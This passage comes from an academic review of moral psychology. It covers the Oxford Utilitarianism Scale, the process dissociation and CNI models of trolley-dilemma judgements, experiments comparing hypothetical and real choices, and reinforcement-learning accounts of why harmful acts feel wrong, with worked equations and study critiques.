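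It isn't clear that the two halves measure separate attitudes in every population. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026) used a Chinese version and reported reliability figures, which rise towards 1 as people's answers to different items agree more closely. The figure was 0.89 for all nine items, higher than for either half (0.79 and 0.86). If the two attitudes had been unrelated, it should have been nearer 0.7. Perhaps the attitudes are related in that population, or perhaps some participants agreed with most statements regardless of their content. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025) notes that researchers can also add the halves into one overall score. That would bring back the original ambiguity, because a callous person and a generous one could get the same total.

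The scale records which principles people accept in general. It can't reveal what moved them in a particular dilemma.

### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed that problem with process dissociation, a method from memory research. They compared dilemmas in which the two inclinations favour different answers with dilemmas in which they favour the same one.

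In one dilemma, a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, but aversion to harm opposes it, so this version is incongruent. In the congruent version, a group of children is standing where the old lady was. Swerving would do more harm than driving on, so both inclinations oppose it. Participants judged ten such pairs.

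Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer. When it does, the person rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. With probability 1 − U, concern for outcomes does not determine the answer. Aversion to harm then does so with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both versions. If neither inclination operates, the model assumes that the person accepts the harm. The rates of rejection are therefore:

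P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. If someone rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones, then U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and D = 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. She would accept the harm in 40 of 100 incongruent dilemmas. Under the model, 30 of those acceptances come from concern for outcomes and the other 10 from the absence of either inclination.

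A man might reject the harm in 70% of congruent dilemmas and, like her, in 60% of incongruent ones. His U is then 0.10 and his D is about 0.67. The two would look identical on ordinary trolley problems, which are all incongruent. With process dissociation, we can see that she has more of both inclinations, which is the difference between Anna and Ben.

Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered U without affecting D, while encouraging empathy raised D without affecting U. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which the correlation between U and D averaged 0.10. If the two were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be strongly negative. In 2018 Conway, Greene and two co-authors used the method to answer Kahane. They argued that sacrificial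 judgements do reflect concern for the greater good once researchers separate that concern from weak aversion to harm.

Ludwig and colleagues then used process dissociation to ask why people object more to harm that involves personal force or serves as a means. In their experiments, such harm both raised D and lowered U, two effects that a count of yes and no answers could not have separated. By this measure, people are reluctant to push the man in Footbridge partly because pushing is more repellent than pulling a lever, and partly because the number of lives has less influence on their answer.

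However, U does not measure only reasoning, and D does not measure only feeling. Ludwig and colleagues report that making the bad outcome more upsetting raises both, so emotion can contribute to U. They also cite evidence that D partly reflects deliberate use of moral principles. A high U also does not imply benevolence. In *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the dilemmas to 488 people and found that those who loved money more had higher U and lower D.

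The estimates also depend on the order of the two inclinations in the model. In Conway and Gawronski's equations, aversion to harm affects an answer only when concern for outcomes has not already determined it. If we reverse the order, the woman who rejected harm in 90% and 60% of cases has a D of 0.60 and a U of 0.75, instead of 0.86 and 0.30. Both versions fit her answers perfectly. Comparing people or conditions under one version of the model is therefore safer than concluding from a single pair of estimates that aversion influences someone more than concern for outcomes does.

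### The CNI model

In these dilemmas, as in Footbridge, following the rule against harm means doing nothing. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (2022) criticises trolley-type cases for confounding moral principle with inaction. A person who dislikes intervening in anything will therefore give the same answers as a committed deontologist.

Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to deal with this. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The model needs some dilemmas in which a norm requires action. For example, a doctor has a duty to treat the patient in front of her, but treating him would use up a drug that could save five others.

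The processing tree has three steps. With probability C, the person chooses the option with the better consequences. If consequences do not determine the choice, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither determines it, the person declines to act with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Combining the two kinds of norm with the two kinds of outcome gives four types of dilemma. They are shown here with the rates of inaction for someone whose C is 0.2, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6.

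| Dilemma | Probability of not acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting; acting would do more good than harm | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.64 |
| Norm forbids acting; acting would do more harm than good | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.84 |
| Norm requires acting; acting would do more good than harm | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.24 |
| Norm requires acting; acting would do more harm than good | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.44 |

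Researchers calculate C, N and I from the observed rates. Changing the consequences while keeping the norm fixed changes the rate by 0.20, which is C. Changing the norm while keeping the consequences fixed changes it by 0.40, which equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.5. Researchers then calculate I from the remaining inaction.

The first two rows are also the incongruent and congruent dilemmas used in process dissociation. Applying that older method to those rows alone would give a U of 0.20, the same as C, and a D of 0.80. In the CNI model, this D equals N + (1 − N)I, so it combines respect for the norm with reluctance to act.

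Separating the two changed the interpretation of some earlier results. When Gawronski and colleagues put people under cognitive load, their preference for inaction grew, but their sensitivity to consequences did not detectably change. That conflicts with the process dissociation finding and with the idea that load interferes with reasoning about outcomes. A member of the team also explained on the website Minds Online that, in the model, people high in psychopathy were less sensitive to both norms and consequences, and more willing to act whatever the circumstances. Calling their answers utilitarian is therefore misleading, because these people resemble Ben, who approves of the push without caring much about the five.

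The same team member acknowledged that the model is seriously limited because it can describe groups but not individuals. The set has too few dilemmas to fit the model to one person's answers.

### Can these models test dual-process theory?

Quinlan and Cohen argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that researchers who label answers "consequentialist" and "deontological" have already assumed the theory they mean to test. They identify three assumptions behind the labels. The first, exclusivity, is that people facing a dilemma use only consequentialist or non-consequentialist reasoning, and never guess or ask what a virtuous person would do. The second, the prescriptive assumption, is that each kind of reasoning always favours one answer. The third, infallibility, is that people never make mistakes in that reasoning.

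If half the participants in Switch divert the trolley, researchers usually conclude that half reasoned about consequences and half did not. But they might all have been guessing if exclusivity is false, or all have been consequentialists who often made mistakes if infallibility is false. Quinlan and Cohen say that process dissociation and the CNI model have the same problem, because researchers using either one must specify in advance which answer each inclination favours and treat any other answer as a sign that the inclination was absent.

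We can check how much this matters by applying the models to invented participants. One decides every dilemma by coin toss, so he rejects harm in half of the congruent dilemmas and half of the incongruent ones. Process dissociation gives him a U of 0 and a D of 0.50, which would indicate a sizeable aversion to harm, although he has none. Another participant thinks only about outcomes but gets the answer wrong one time in five. She rejects harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 20% of incongruent ones, so her U is 0.60 and her D is again 0.50. The criticism is therefore justified for process dissociation.

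The CNI model does better with both the coin-tosser and the error-prone consequentialist. For the coin-tosser, it gives a C and an N of 0, meaning no sensitivity to consequences or norms, and an I of 0.50, meaning no preference between acting and not acting. For the error-prone consequentialist, it gives a C of 0.60, an N of 0 and an I of 0.50. The C underestimates how consistently she thinks about outcomes, but the N is correct, since she gives norms no weight. The model can also fail to fit, because it uses three parameters to explain four rates. For example, it predicts that a change in consequences will shift answers by the same amount whether the norm forbids the action or requires it, and real answers could contradict that.

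The prescriptive assumption is harder to defend. Someone may approve of pushing the man because she believes she has a duty to rescue people, and researchers would count her answer as consequentialist. Someone else may refuse because he doubts that a body would stop a trolley, and they would count his as deontological. Quinlan and Cohen cite a check in which five professional philosophers examined dilemmas adapted from Greene's and found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones. Better dilemmas would help, but researchers still couldn't use an equation to work out people's reasons from their answers.

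Even so, these models can test the theory to some extent. The equations of process dissociation don't guarantee that cognitive load will lower U but not D, or that encouraging empathy will change D but not U. Either experiment could have turned out differently, and the CNI model did produce a different result for load. These experiments can show that two influences on an answer vary separately, but they can't rule out the single weighing system that Greene concedes is possible, because such a system could also respond to both manipulations.

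Quinlan and Cohen favour a single process of roughly this kind. In psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop, a person compares how valuable the two options seem and accumulates evidence until one is clearly ahead. Decisions are slow and inconsistent when the values are close. According to Quinlan and Cohen, the theory accounts for over 90% of the variance in experimental data. It treats reluctance in Footbridge as a response bias, meaning that people start closer to "do nothing" and need more evidence to push. The theory may describe the answers well, but it doesn't explain why pushing a man should create this bias when pulling a lever doesn't. An aversion to pushing people is still a plausible cause of the bias.

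### Do hypothetical answers predict conduct?

Answers to trolley problems could be poor measures of reasoning and still be good predictors of what people do. Francis, Howard and colleagues tested this in *Virtual Morality* (2016) by building the Footbridge dilemma in virtual reality. Some participants wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five people on the track. A voice told them that they could save the five by pushing him. They then had ten seconds to do this with a joystick, while the people below shouted for help. Other participants read the dilemma as text.

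In the first study, with 40 students, 70% of the virtual reality group pushed the man, while 20% of the readers thought pushing was acceptable and 10% said they would do it. In a second study, with 60 members of the public, 63% pushed, while 10% of readers approved. Heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in virtual reality, several beats more than among the readers, but people whose heart rates rose more were no less likely to push. Greene's theory suggests that a more distressing version of the dilemma should lead to fewer consequentialist choices, but here it led to far more. Francis and colleagues think that seeing and hearing the five potential victims made people more averse to letting them die.

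More mundane explanations are possible. Everyone wearing the headset knew that nobody would die, and the voice mentioned pushing but not the reasons against it. The readers and the pushers were also different people, so the study can't show that anyone acted against their own judgement. In the second study, the virtual reality group happened to score considerably higher on psychopathy, although the scores did not predict who pushed within either group.

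Bostyn et al. used live mice, which could really suffer, as the potential victims. A week or two after answering the ten hypothetical dilemmas, students came to a laboratory where two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, were wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. (The machine delivered no shocks.) Of the 192 students who completed the experiment, 16% left the five mice to be shocked. Of another 83 students, who only read about the set-up, 34% said they would do the same.

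Answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did not significantly predict what students did when they faced real mice. Among students who only read about the mice, each extra point of approval on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds of choosing to press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14). Among those who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, not significantly different from 1, which would mean no relation. Bostyn et al. took this as evidence against a link between hypothetical answers and real behavior.

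A moderate link remains possible, however, because the published figures for the real mice imply a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 and 2.14. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to critics that the study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the hypothetical one, but that is hard to reconcile with such a wide range. The comparison also made a link more likely to appear in the hypothetical version, because students in that version judged the mice immediately after the other dilemmas and may have wanted to be consistent.

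Hypothetical answers did predict how the students felt. Those who had approved of more sacrifices had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable making it. Students with more empathy for mice felt more uncomfortable, but they were no more or less likely to press the button. Discomfort averaged 5.3 out of 7, yet 84% of the students pressed the button. This evidence suggests that people's answers to trolley problems predict how they will feel about causing harm better than whether they will cause it.

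Bostyn et al. attribute the button-pressing to a genuine concern for the greater good, but other experiments make it risky to generalise from this. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) cite work in which the harm was lost meals for children in an orphanage, and the difference between real and hypothetical choices was in the opposite direction. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall et al. (2012) found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money in a real situation than in an imagined one, so real situations can evidently make people more willing to cause harm even when nobody else benefits.

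A newer experiment gave people a similar choice about painful shocks to human volunteers. *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, the researchers' article in Psyche, reports only a very modest connection between hypothetical answers and real choices. Some participants thought that pain was less distressing in a group than alone. Someone who lets the group take the shock for that reason has thought about outcomes and may be trying to minimise suffering, but the usual scoring would record the choice as deontological.

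## Why can an act feel wrong to someone who believes it does no harm?

Someone gets hurt in every sacrificial dilemma, so a person who refuses to push the man in Footbridge might be recoiling from the push or from his death. Pretend violence separates the two because no one is hurt. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked volunteers to fire a disabled handgun at an experimenter's face and draw a rubber knife across his throat. The volunteers knew these actions were harmless, but their blood vessels still tightened, as they do under threat.

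The aversion seems to fail the updating test, because it remained even when people believed the act was harmless. One explanation is that people learn to value acts in two ways, and only one depends on what they believe the act will cause.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued that Greene's contrast between emotion and reasoning is too crude. Nobody would be tempted to push the man just because five is a larger number than one, so people must also care about saving the five. And the reaction against pushing must involve some analysis of the scene, since it distinguishes pushing someone from pulling a lever. Cushman proposed that both processes assign value, one to acts, such as pushing somebody, and the other to outcomes, such as five deaths. Crockett made a similar proposal in *Models of morality* (2013).

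Both took the distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines can use reward and punishment to learn which acts to choose. To compute an outcome-based (or model-based) value, a person predicts what an act would lead to and rates the result. An action-based (or model-free) value is a single stored number for the act, which past rewards and punishments have raised or lowered. It includes no information about what the act causes.

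The standard rule for updating a model-free value is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the stored value of doing act a in situation s. The immediate reward or punishment is r, and max Q(s′,a′) is the stored value of the best act available in the next situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the stored value implied. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects each time.

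A model-based value comes from a different calculation:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

To calculate an act's expected value, the learner multiplies the probability, P, of each situation the act might lead to by how good that situation would be, then adds up the results. How good a situation would be includes its immediate value, R, and the value of the best act available from there.

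Suppose a hungry rat can pull a chain that lowers a lever, then press the lever to get food worth 10. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the stored values of the chain and the lever start at 0. On the first trial, pulling the chain brings no food and leads to a lever with a stored value of 0, so the chain's value stays at 0. Pressing the lever brings food, so the lever's value rises to 0 + 0.5(10 − 0) = 5. On the second trial, the chain leads to a lever worth 5, so the chain's value rises to 0 + 0.5(0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

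| Trial | Stored value of pulling the chain | Stored value of pressing the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The value of the food spreads back to the chain, although neither number contains any information about food. A rat with an accurate causal model could instead calculate that pressing the lever is worth 10 and pulling the chain is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

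### The rat that is no longer hungry

The devaluation experiment shows that the two kinds of value can differ. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, take it out of the apparatus, let it eat until it wants no more, and put it back. Under some conditions, the rat keeps pressing. Ayars (2016) writes in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that this happens when brain lesions prevent the model-based system from guiding behaviour. Under other conditions, rats behave as though they expect food but do not want it, which suggests that they have both systems.

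In the example, food is now worth 0 to the rat, so the model-based values of the lever and the chain drop to 0 immediately, but their stored values are still 8.75 and 4.5. If the rat pulls the chain again, the chain's stored value rises to 6.19, because the chain leads to a lever with a high stored value. The lever's stored value falls only when the rat presses the lever and gets food it doesn't want, to 4.38 after the first press and 2.19 after the second. The rat can therefore fail the updating test at first and pass it after enough unrewarding presses.

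A moral case could work the same way. Suppose a girl pushes three children in the playground. Each time, the child cries and a teacher scolds her, and the two outcomes together are worth −10 to her. With the same learning rate, her stored value for pushing falls to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Years later she is an actor and has to push a stunt performer onto a mattress. She thinks there is a 99% chance of a good take, worth 2, and a 1% chance of an injury, worth −10. The expected value of pushing is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−10) = 1.88.

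Her beliefs therefore give her a reason to push, but the stored value counts against it. If she weights the two equally, the total is about −3.4, and she will be reluctant to push. Pushing would come out ahead of doing nothing only if she gave the expected value more than 82% of the weight. This assumes that her aversion carries over from the playground to the film set. The stored value belongs to an act in a situation, and the formula does not determine which new situations are similar enough for it to apply.

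### How beliefs can retrain feelings

A causal model can also change the stored values. Crockett describes a class of algorithms called Dyna, which learn from imagined trials as well as real ones. The actor might rehearse the scene in her head, with the stunt performer landing safely on the mattress. If each rehearsal counts as an experience worth 1.88, three of them raise her stored value from −8.75 to −3.4, −0.8 and then 0.6. Imagined pushes probably teach people less than real ones, so she may need many more rehearsals. Her belief would then have changed her feeling, though not immediately. People who give up meat for moral reasons and later come to find it disgusting may have learned in a similar way. The philosopher Peter Railton's *Moral Learning* (2016) also treats affect as a learning system.

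Crockett suggests that when adults tell a child what happens to people who hit others, the child can acquire an aversion to hitting without having hit anyone. The account has to include some way of learning an aversion without performing the act, because most people have never committed the violent acts they condemn. People might also learn by watching others, but Ayars regards the evidence for this as tentative. Some brain-imaging studies found the relevant prediction-error signals when participants watched someone else receive rewards, but other studies did not.

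Crockett adds a third system, which she calls Pavlovian. It produces fixed responses, such as freezing or drawing back at the prospect of something bad. She compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an act. People object less to a version of Footbridge where a switch drops the man through a trapdoor than to one where someone pushes him, even though the outcomes are the same. She explains this by saying that flipping switches has not led to tears and scoldings in the past, and that pushing brings to mind fearful faces, screams and gore.

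She also uses the Pavlovian system to explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. When people trace an act's consequences and reach something horrible, they may reflexively stop thinking about that line of consequences, which she calls pruning. If each life saved counts as 1 and each death as −1, sacrificing one to save five is worth 4. Pruning might, for example, halve the weight of the man's death and of everything that follows from it. Then, if the trolley hits him on a side track, the five are safe whether or not it kills him, and the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If he falls through the trapdoor, the five survive only because the trolley hits him, so their survival also loses half its weight, and the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

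If this explanation is right, a feeling can distort a person's calculation as well as compete with it. Crockett offers it only as a possibility. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether participants give less thought to the five people in the trapdoor case.

### Fake guns and rubber knives

The theory predicts that some acts will be unpleasant to perform even when the person expects no bad outcome. The main experiment in *Simulating Murder* divided 108 volunteers into three groups. The first performed five pretend attacks. They used the gun and the knife, hit an experimenter's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else do these things. The third made similar movements without pretending to attack anyone, such as hammering an imaginary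 nail or cutting a cardboard loaf.

Cushman and colleagues measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow and which other researchers have linked to negative stress. While participants were waiting to begin, it rose by an average of 75 units in those who would perform the attacks, 34 in those who would watch and 29 in those who would do the harmless tasks. If the reaction came from imagining the victim's injuries, it should have been about as strong in the people waiting to watch, since they would see the same pretend injuries.

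The researchers found no difference in reported feelings between participants who performed the attacks and those who watched, though both groups reported feeling worse afterwards than the third group. The evidence for a special aversion to performing harm therefore comes from blood-vessel measurements rather than participants' reports. Those measurements are incomplete, because equipment failures and other problems left 33 participants without usable data.

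The comparison also has a problem, because the people with harmless tasks had no partner, while the attackers had to do something bizarre to a stranger. Some of the attackers' extra stress could have been embarrassment, or worry about being responsible if a prop failed. A group that did something odd but gentle to the experimenter, such as painting his rubber hand, would have helped rule this out.

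People with stronger vascular reactions were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several in dilemmas they answered afterwards (a correlation of −0.32 among 71 people). An earlier experiment found almost the same correlation when the stressful task was counting backwards in sevens, so the correlation probably reflects how strongly people react to stress in general, rather than what they have learned about particular acts. Participants who performed the attacks also judged the dilemmas no differently from the other groups.

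Cushman and colleagues point out that action-based aversion can be absent when it is most needed. Signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb feels nothing like hitting someone, so it may provoke little aversion even in a person who knows exactly the harm that will follow.

### Aversion to acts and aversion to suffering

Recoiling from an act differs from judging it wrong, especially when someone else performs it. But Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people condemn harmful acts partly because they would hate to perform them. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tested this in five experiments in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*. To measure aversion to acts, they asked people how upset they would be to do harmless but violent-looking things, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife. To measure aversion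 to outcomes, they asked how upset people would be to see or hear someone suffer, such as someone stepping on broken glass. Participants also judged sacrificial dilemmas.

In the first experiment, with 330 people, the two aversions predicted condemnation of the harm about equally well (correlations of 0.35 and 0.34). Answering the questions just before the dilemmas might have influenced the judgements, so the second experiment used 93 people who had judged the dilemmas two to three years earlier. Aversion to acts still predicted their judgements (0.31). Aversion to outcomes predicted them only weakly (0.18) and added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for aversion to acts. The third experiment hid the important questions among many irrelevant ones and gave each kind to a different group of 73. The correlations were 0.49 for acts and 0.15 for outcomes, a difference that was barely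 statistically significant.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that someone who hates suffering has a reason to spare the one victim and also a reason to save the five. The two reasons may cancel out, so people's aversion to suffering may fail to predict their verdicts even though it strongly affects their judgements.

Their last experiment avoided this problem by removing the five. A terminally ill man, John, asks to be killed, and an acquaintance agrees. One group rated how wrong it would be to kill John by each of 23 methods, including pills, suffocation and a gunshot to the head. A second group rated how much he would suffer. A third imagined acting out the killings in a film, with no possibility of injury, and rated how much that would upset them. Ratings of upset and suffering were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.13), but each was strongly correlated with wrongness (0.66 for upset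 and 0.68 for suffering). Together they explained 79% of the variation in wrongness ratings between methods.

The figure is high partly because the researchers averaged over about 50 people in each group, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. But the design is good because the people who judged wrongness had not rated upset or suffering. The result suggests that how an act feels and what people believe it causes both affect their judgements, as the test of combination requires. A later reply, *Not just bad actions*, also argues that concern about bad outcomes contributes to the condemnation of harm in moral dilemmas.

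People differ in how they think they judge other people's behaviour. In *Act versus Impact*, Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman showed 612 visitors to a research website two descriptions of how someone might do this. In one, the person asks whether they could have done the same thing in good conscience. In the other, they consider everyone the act affects. The first appealed to 234 people and the second to 373. Social conservatives were somewhat more likely to choose the first, but the differences were small. People can also favour both approaches, since those who agreed with statements about following one's feelings also tended to agree with statements about helping others and preventing suffering (a correlation of 0.47).

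### Learning from harm to others

These studies measure aversions people already have, so they can't show how people acquired them. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) studied the learning itself in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. Each of the 36 people in their final sample made 272 choices that could lead to painful electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger.

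The experiment used a two-step task, the standard way to separate the two kinds of learning. Participants chose between two pictures. Each picture led to a particular coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30%. There they chose between two more pictures and then saw whether there was a shock. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone but this time leads to yellow, and a shock follows. A model-free learner will avoid A because choosing it ended badly, whereas a model-based learner will choose A again because it is the best way to stay out of yellow.

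Participants used both model-free and model-based learning. They relied more on model-free learning when the shocks were for a stranger than when they were for themselves, mainly because they were more likely to abandon a choice after it had led to pain, regardless of how it had done so. In a computational model of their choices, where a weight of 0 means purely model-free and 1 purely model-based, the average weight was 0.45 for strangers and 0.55 for themselves. In a separate analysis that measured the two influences independently, participants showed more model-free learning for strangers but no less model-based learning.

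Indifference to strangers doesn't explain this very well. Participants rated the strangers' shocks as just as unpleasant as their own, took as long to decide, and reacted more strongly to the strangers' pain. Simulated learners of both kinds accumulated about the same number of shocks, so the model-free approach did not cause more suffering. Lockwood and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out differences in effort or uncertainty. Choices that look model-free may also have come from a causal model that the researchers had not considered.

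The analyses linking learning to moral judgement were exploratory, and their results were mixed. People who most strongly rejected instrumental harm on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale were more model-free when learning for strangers (a correlation of 0.37, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 0.62), as Cushman and Crockett would predict. Participants also judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would be to perform. But on several measures, the judgements of more model-free learners depended more on the victim's suffering. Participants' learning was not significantly related to how much the unpleasantness of the act affected their judgements, although the simple version of the theory predicts a link there.

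This makes some sense, because model-free learning responds to outcomes after they happen. Someone who drops a choice as soon as it hurts a stranger is very sensitive to the stranger's pain, but doesn't consider whether the choice or bad luck caused it.

### Learning which moral strategy to trust

People may also learn whether to follow rules or weigh consequences. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, give the example of someone who tells a friend that her outfit is out of style. Before the friend can reply, she reads an unpleasant text message and looks up upset. A model-free learner will be less inclined to tell the truth next time, while a model-based learner will realise that the honest remark probably didn't upset her.

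An earlier study by Maier and two colleagues found that people rely more on a moral strategy after it has turned out well, and that this affected a real decision about donating money. To find out which kind of learning was responsible, Tahmasebi and colleagues built a moral dilemma into the two-step task. Participants played railway workers who had to direct a runaway wagon of pathogens and explosives onto one of two tracks. On the first, which their boss had forbidden them to use, the wagon might kill a colleague. On the second, it might contaminate a reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills 2% of patients. By cost-benefit reasoning, the forbidden track was the better choice, since it risked one death rather than about two. Either track could also turn out to be harmless.

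The computer sent the wagon to the wrong track 30% of the time. The final sample was 130 people, who each decided 125 times.

| How the wagon reached its track | Outcome | Model-free learner | Model-based learner | Estimated chance that participants repeated their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As directed | Good | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat | 90.2% |
| As directed | Bad | More likely to switch | More likely to switch | 87.0% |
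| Computer error | Good | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch | 88.6% |
| Computer error | Bad | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat | 88.7% |

A good outcome made participants more likely to repeat their choice when the wagon went where they had sent it, but it made no detectable difference after a computer error. We would expect this if people use both kinds of learning, because the two have opposite effects after an error and can cancel out. In the computational model, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%, with large differences between participants.

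The effects are small. Participants repeated their previous choice almost nine times in ten, and a bad outcome they had caused lowered that rate by only about three percentage points. Most of them evidently had a settled preference for one of the tracks. Tahmasebi and colleagues also concede that some participants may have learned which key to press or where to send the wagon, rather than how far to trust rules or cost-benefit reasoning. They plan to vary the dilemma from trial to trial, which would show whether what participants learn carries over to different dilemmas.

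### Can a history of punishment explain a moral judgement?

Ayars accepts that model-free learning exists, but doubts that it can explain deontological judgements. Her most basic objection is that people find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong. Most people would hate to hold a live cockroach in their mouth, but they don't think it immoral. The model-free account can explain why people approve of surgeons despite a horror of cutting anyone open, because the operation has good outcomes. It cannot explain the cockroach case in the same way, because people would gain nothing by holding one in their mouth.

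Ayars is right that Cushman's account is at best incomplete. Cushman could reply that only some aversions count as moral, such as those that people learn from a victim's distress or from blame. But a model-free value is a number with no record of where it came from. In the formula, an act worth −8.75 because it made children cry is indistinguishable from one worth −8.75 because it made the person sick. Something else has to mark the aversion as moral, perhaps a belief about rights or about how others would react.

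She also points out that there is little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements. Boxers, for example, have won applause for punching people, so the theory implies that they should condemn a punch outside the ring less than other people do. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, since people who dislike hitting others rarely take up boxing. Miller's experiments show that aversion to an act is associated with condemning it, but not that past punishment produced the aversion. In Lockwood's experiment, people did learn from harm to a stranger, but nobody asked them whether the choices they had learned to avoid seemed morally wrong.

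Similarly, the theory implies that typical ways of hurting people should seem worse than unusual ones. Miller and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which participants' blood pressure rose more when they considered pulling a fake gun's trigger directly than when they considered using a string. This is evidence about aversion, but Ayars asks for evidence about moral judgement.

Her third objection concerns intention. On Cushman's account, a person who pushes the man in Footbridge has to adopt harming him as a subgoal, and choosing to harm people has usually led to distress and reprimands. In Switch, the subgoal is diverting a trolley, which has no such history. Ayars argues that this account depends on assumptions without enough support. An older explanation is that people follow an internal rule, the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect when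 it would be wrong to intend it. Ayars notes that her objection mostly doesn't apply to Crockett's pruning explanation. Haas (2019) defends the general approach by arguing that ordinary mechanisms of valuation can explain evidence others have taken to show that moral thinking relies on rules.

Another difficulty is how broadly the theory defines an act. Putting powder in someone's drink has no history of punishment, so if model-free learning explains why poisoning feels wrong, the stored value must belong to something more abstract, such as "poison a person". But whether the act counts as poisoning depends on what the person adding the powder believes it is. If they learn that it is sugar, the act no longer counts as poisoning, and the aversion should disappear at once. Defining acts abstractly therefore lets the theory cover more cases, but it weakens the theory's distinctive prediction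 that aversion persists when belief changes.

### Do people believe that harmless taboos are harmless?

Moral dumbfounding once seemed to be some of the best evidence for action-based value. If a stored value led Haidt's participants to condemn the brother and sister who had sex, that would explain why they could not explain their verdict, because the value contains no reasons to report. Miller and colleagues also cite evidence that people's own aversion to incest influences how they judge it in others. In earlier studies they cite, feelings often predicted condemnation better than explicit beliefs about harm did.

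The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that people who seem dumbfounded often do not believe the act in the story is harmless. In those cases, their outcome-based values are enough to explain why they condemn it.

Royzman's finding doesn't show where the belief in harm comes from. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray propose that people judge morality through an intuitive template in which someone harms a vulnerable victim. Related research discussed by Miller and colleagues suggests that people automatically perceive harm in acts they see as immoral, even when there is none. Someone who feels that the siblings did wrong might therefore conclude that they must have been harmed, in which case the belief agrees with the feeling only because it adjusted to it.

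In the experiment with pretend attacks, people who fired a gun into a man's face because an experimenter told them it was disabled must have been fairly sure that it was. But the experiment measured how their blood vessels responded, not whether they thought firing the gun was wrong. Participants given the incest story clearly condemned the act, but they may not have believed it was harmless.

Eating a dead pet, another standard case, leaves less room for hidden harm. Hannikainen and colleagues report that people who put more emphasis on acts are more likely to condemn harmless offences of this kind. Their questionnaire also included the statement that if an action truly hurts nobody, it probably isn't wrong. They wrote it to identify people who focus on outcomes, but agreement with it was only weakly related to agreement with the other outcome statements. Even people who think morality is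 about helping others and preventing suffering do not reliably accept that a harmless act is permissible.

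## How does the brain combine feelings with expected outcomes?

Someone on the footbridge who recoils from pushing the man but believes that pushing him would save five lives still has to reach one verdict. In two brain-imaging studies, researchers asked people about the feeling, the outcome and the verdict separately, to find out how the feeling and the outcome contribute to the verdict. Other researchers have studied how verdicts change in patients when injury or disease damages one of the brain regions involved.

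### Feeling, results and verdict as separate questions

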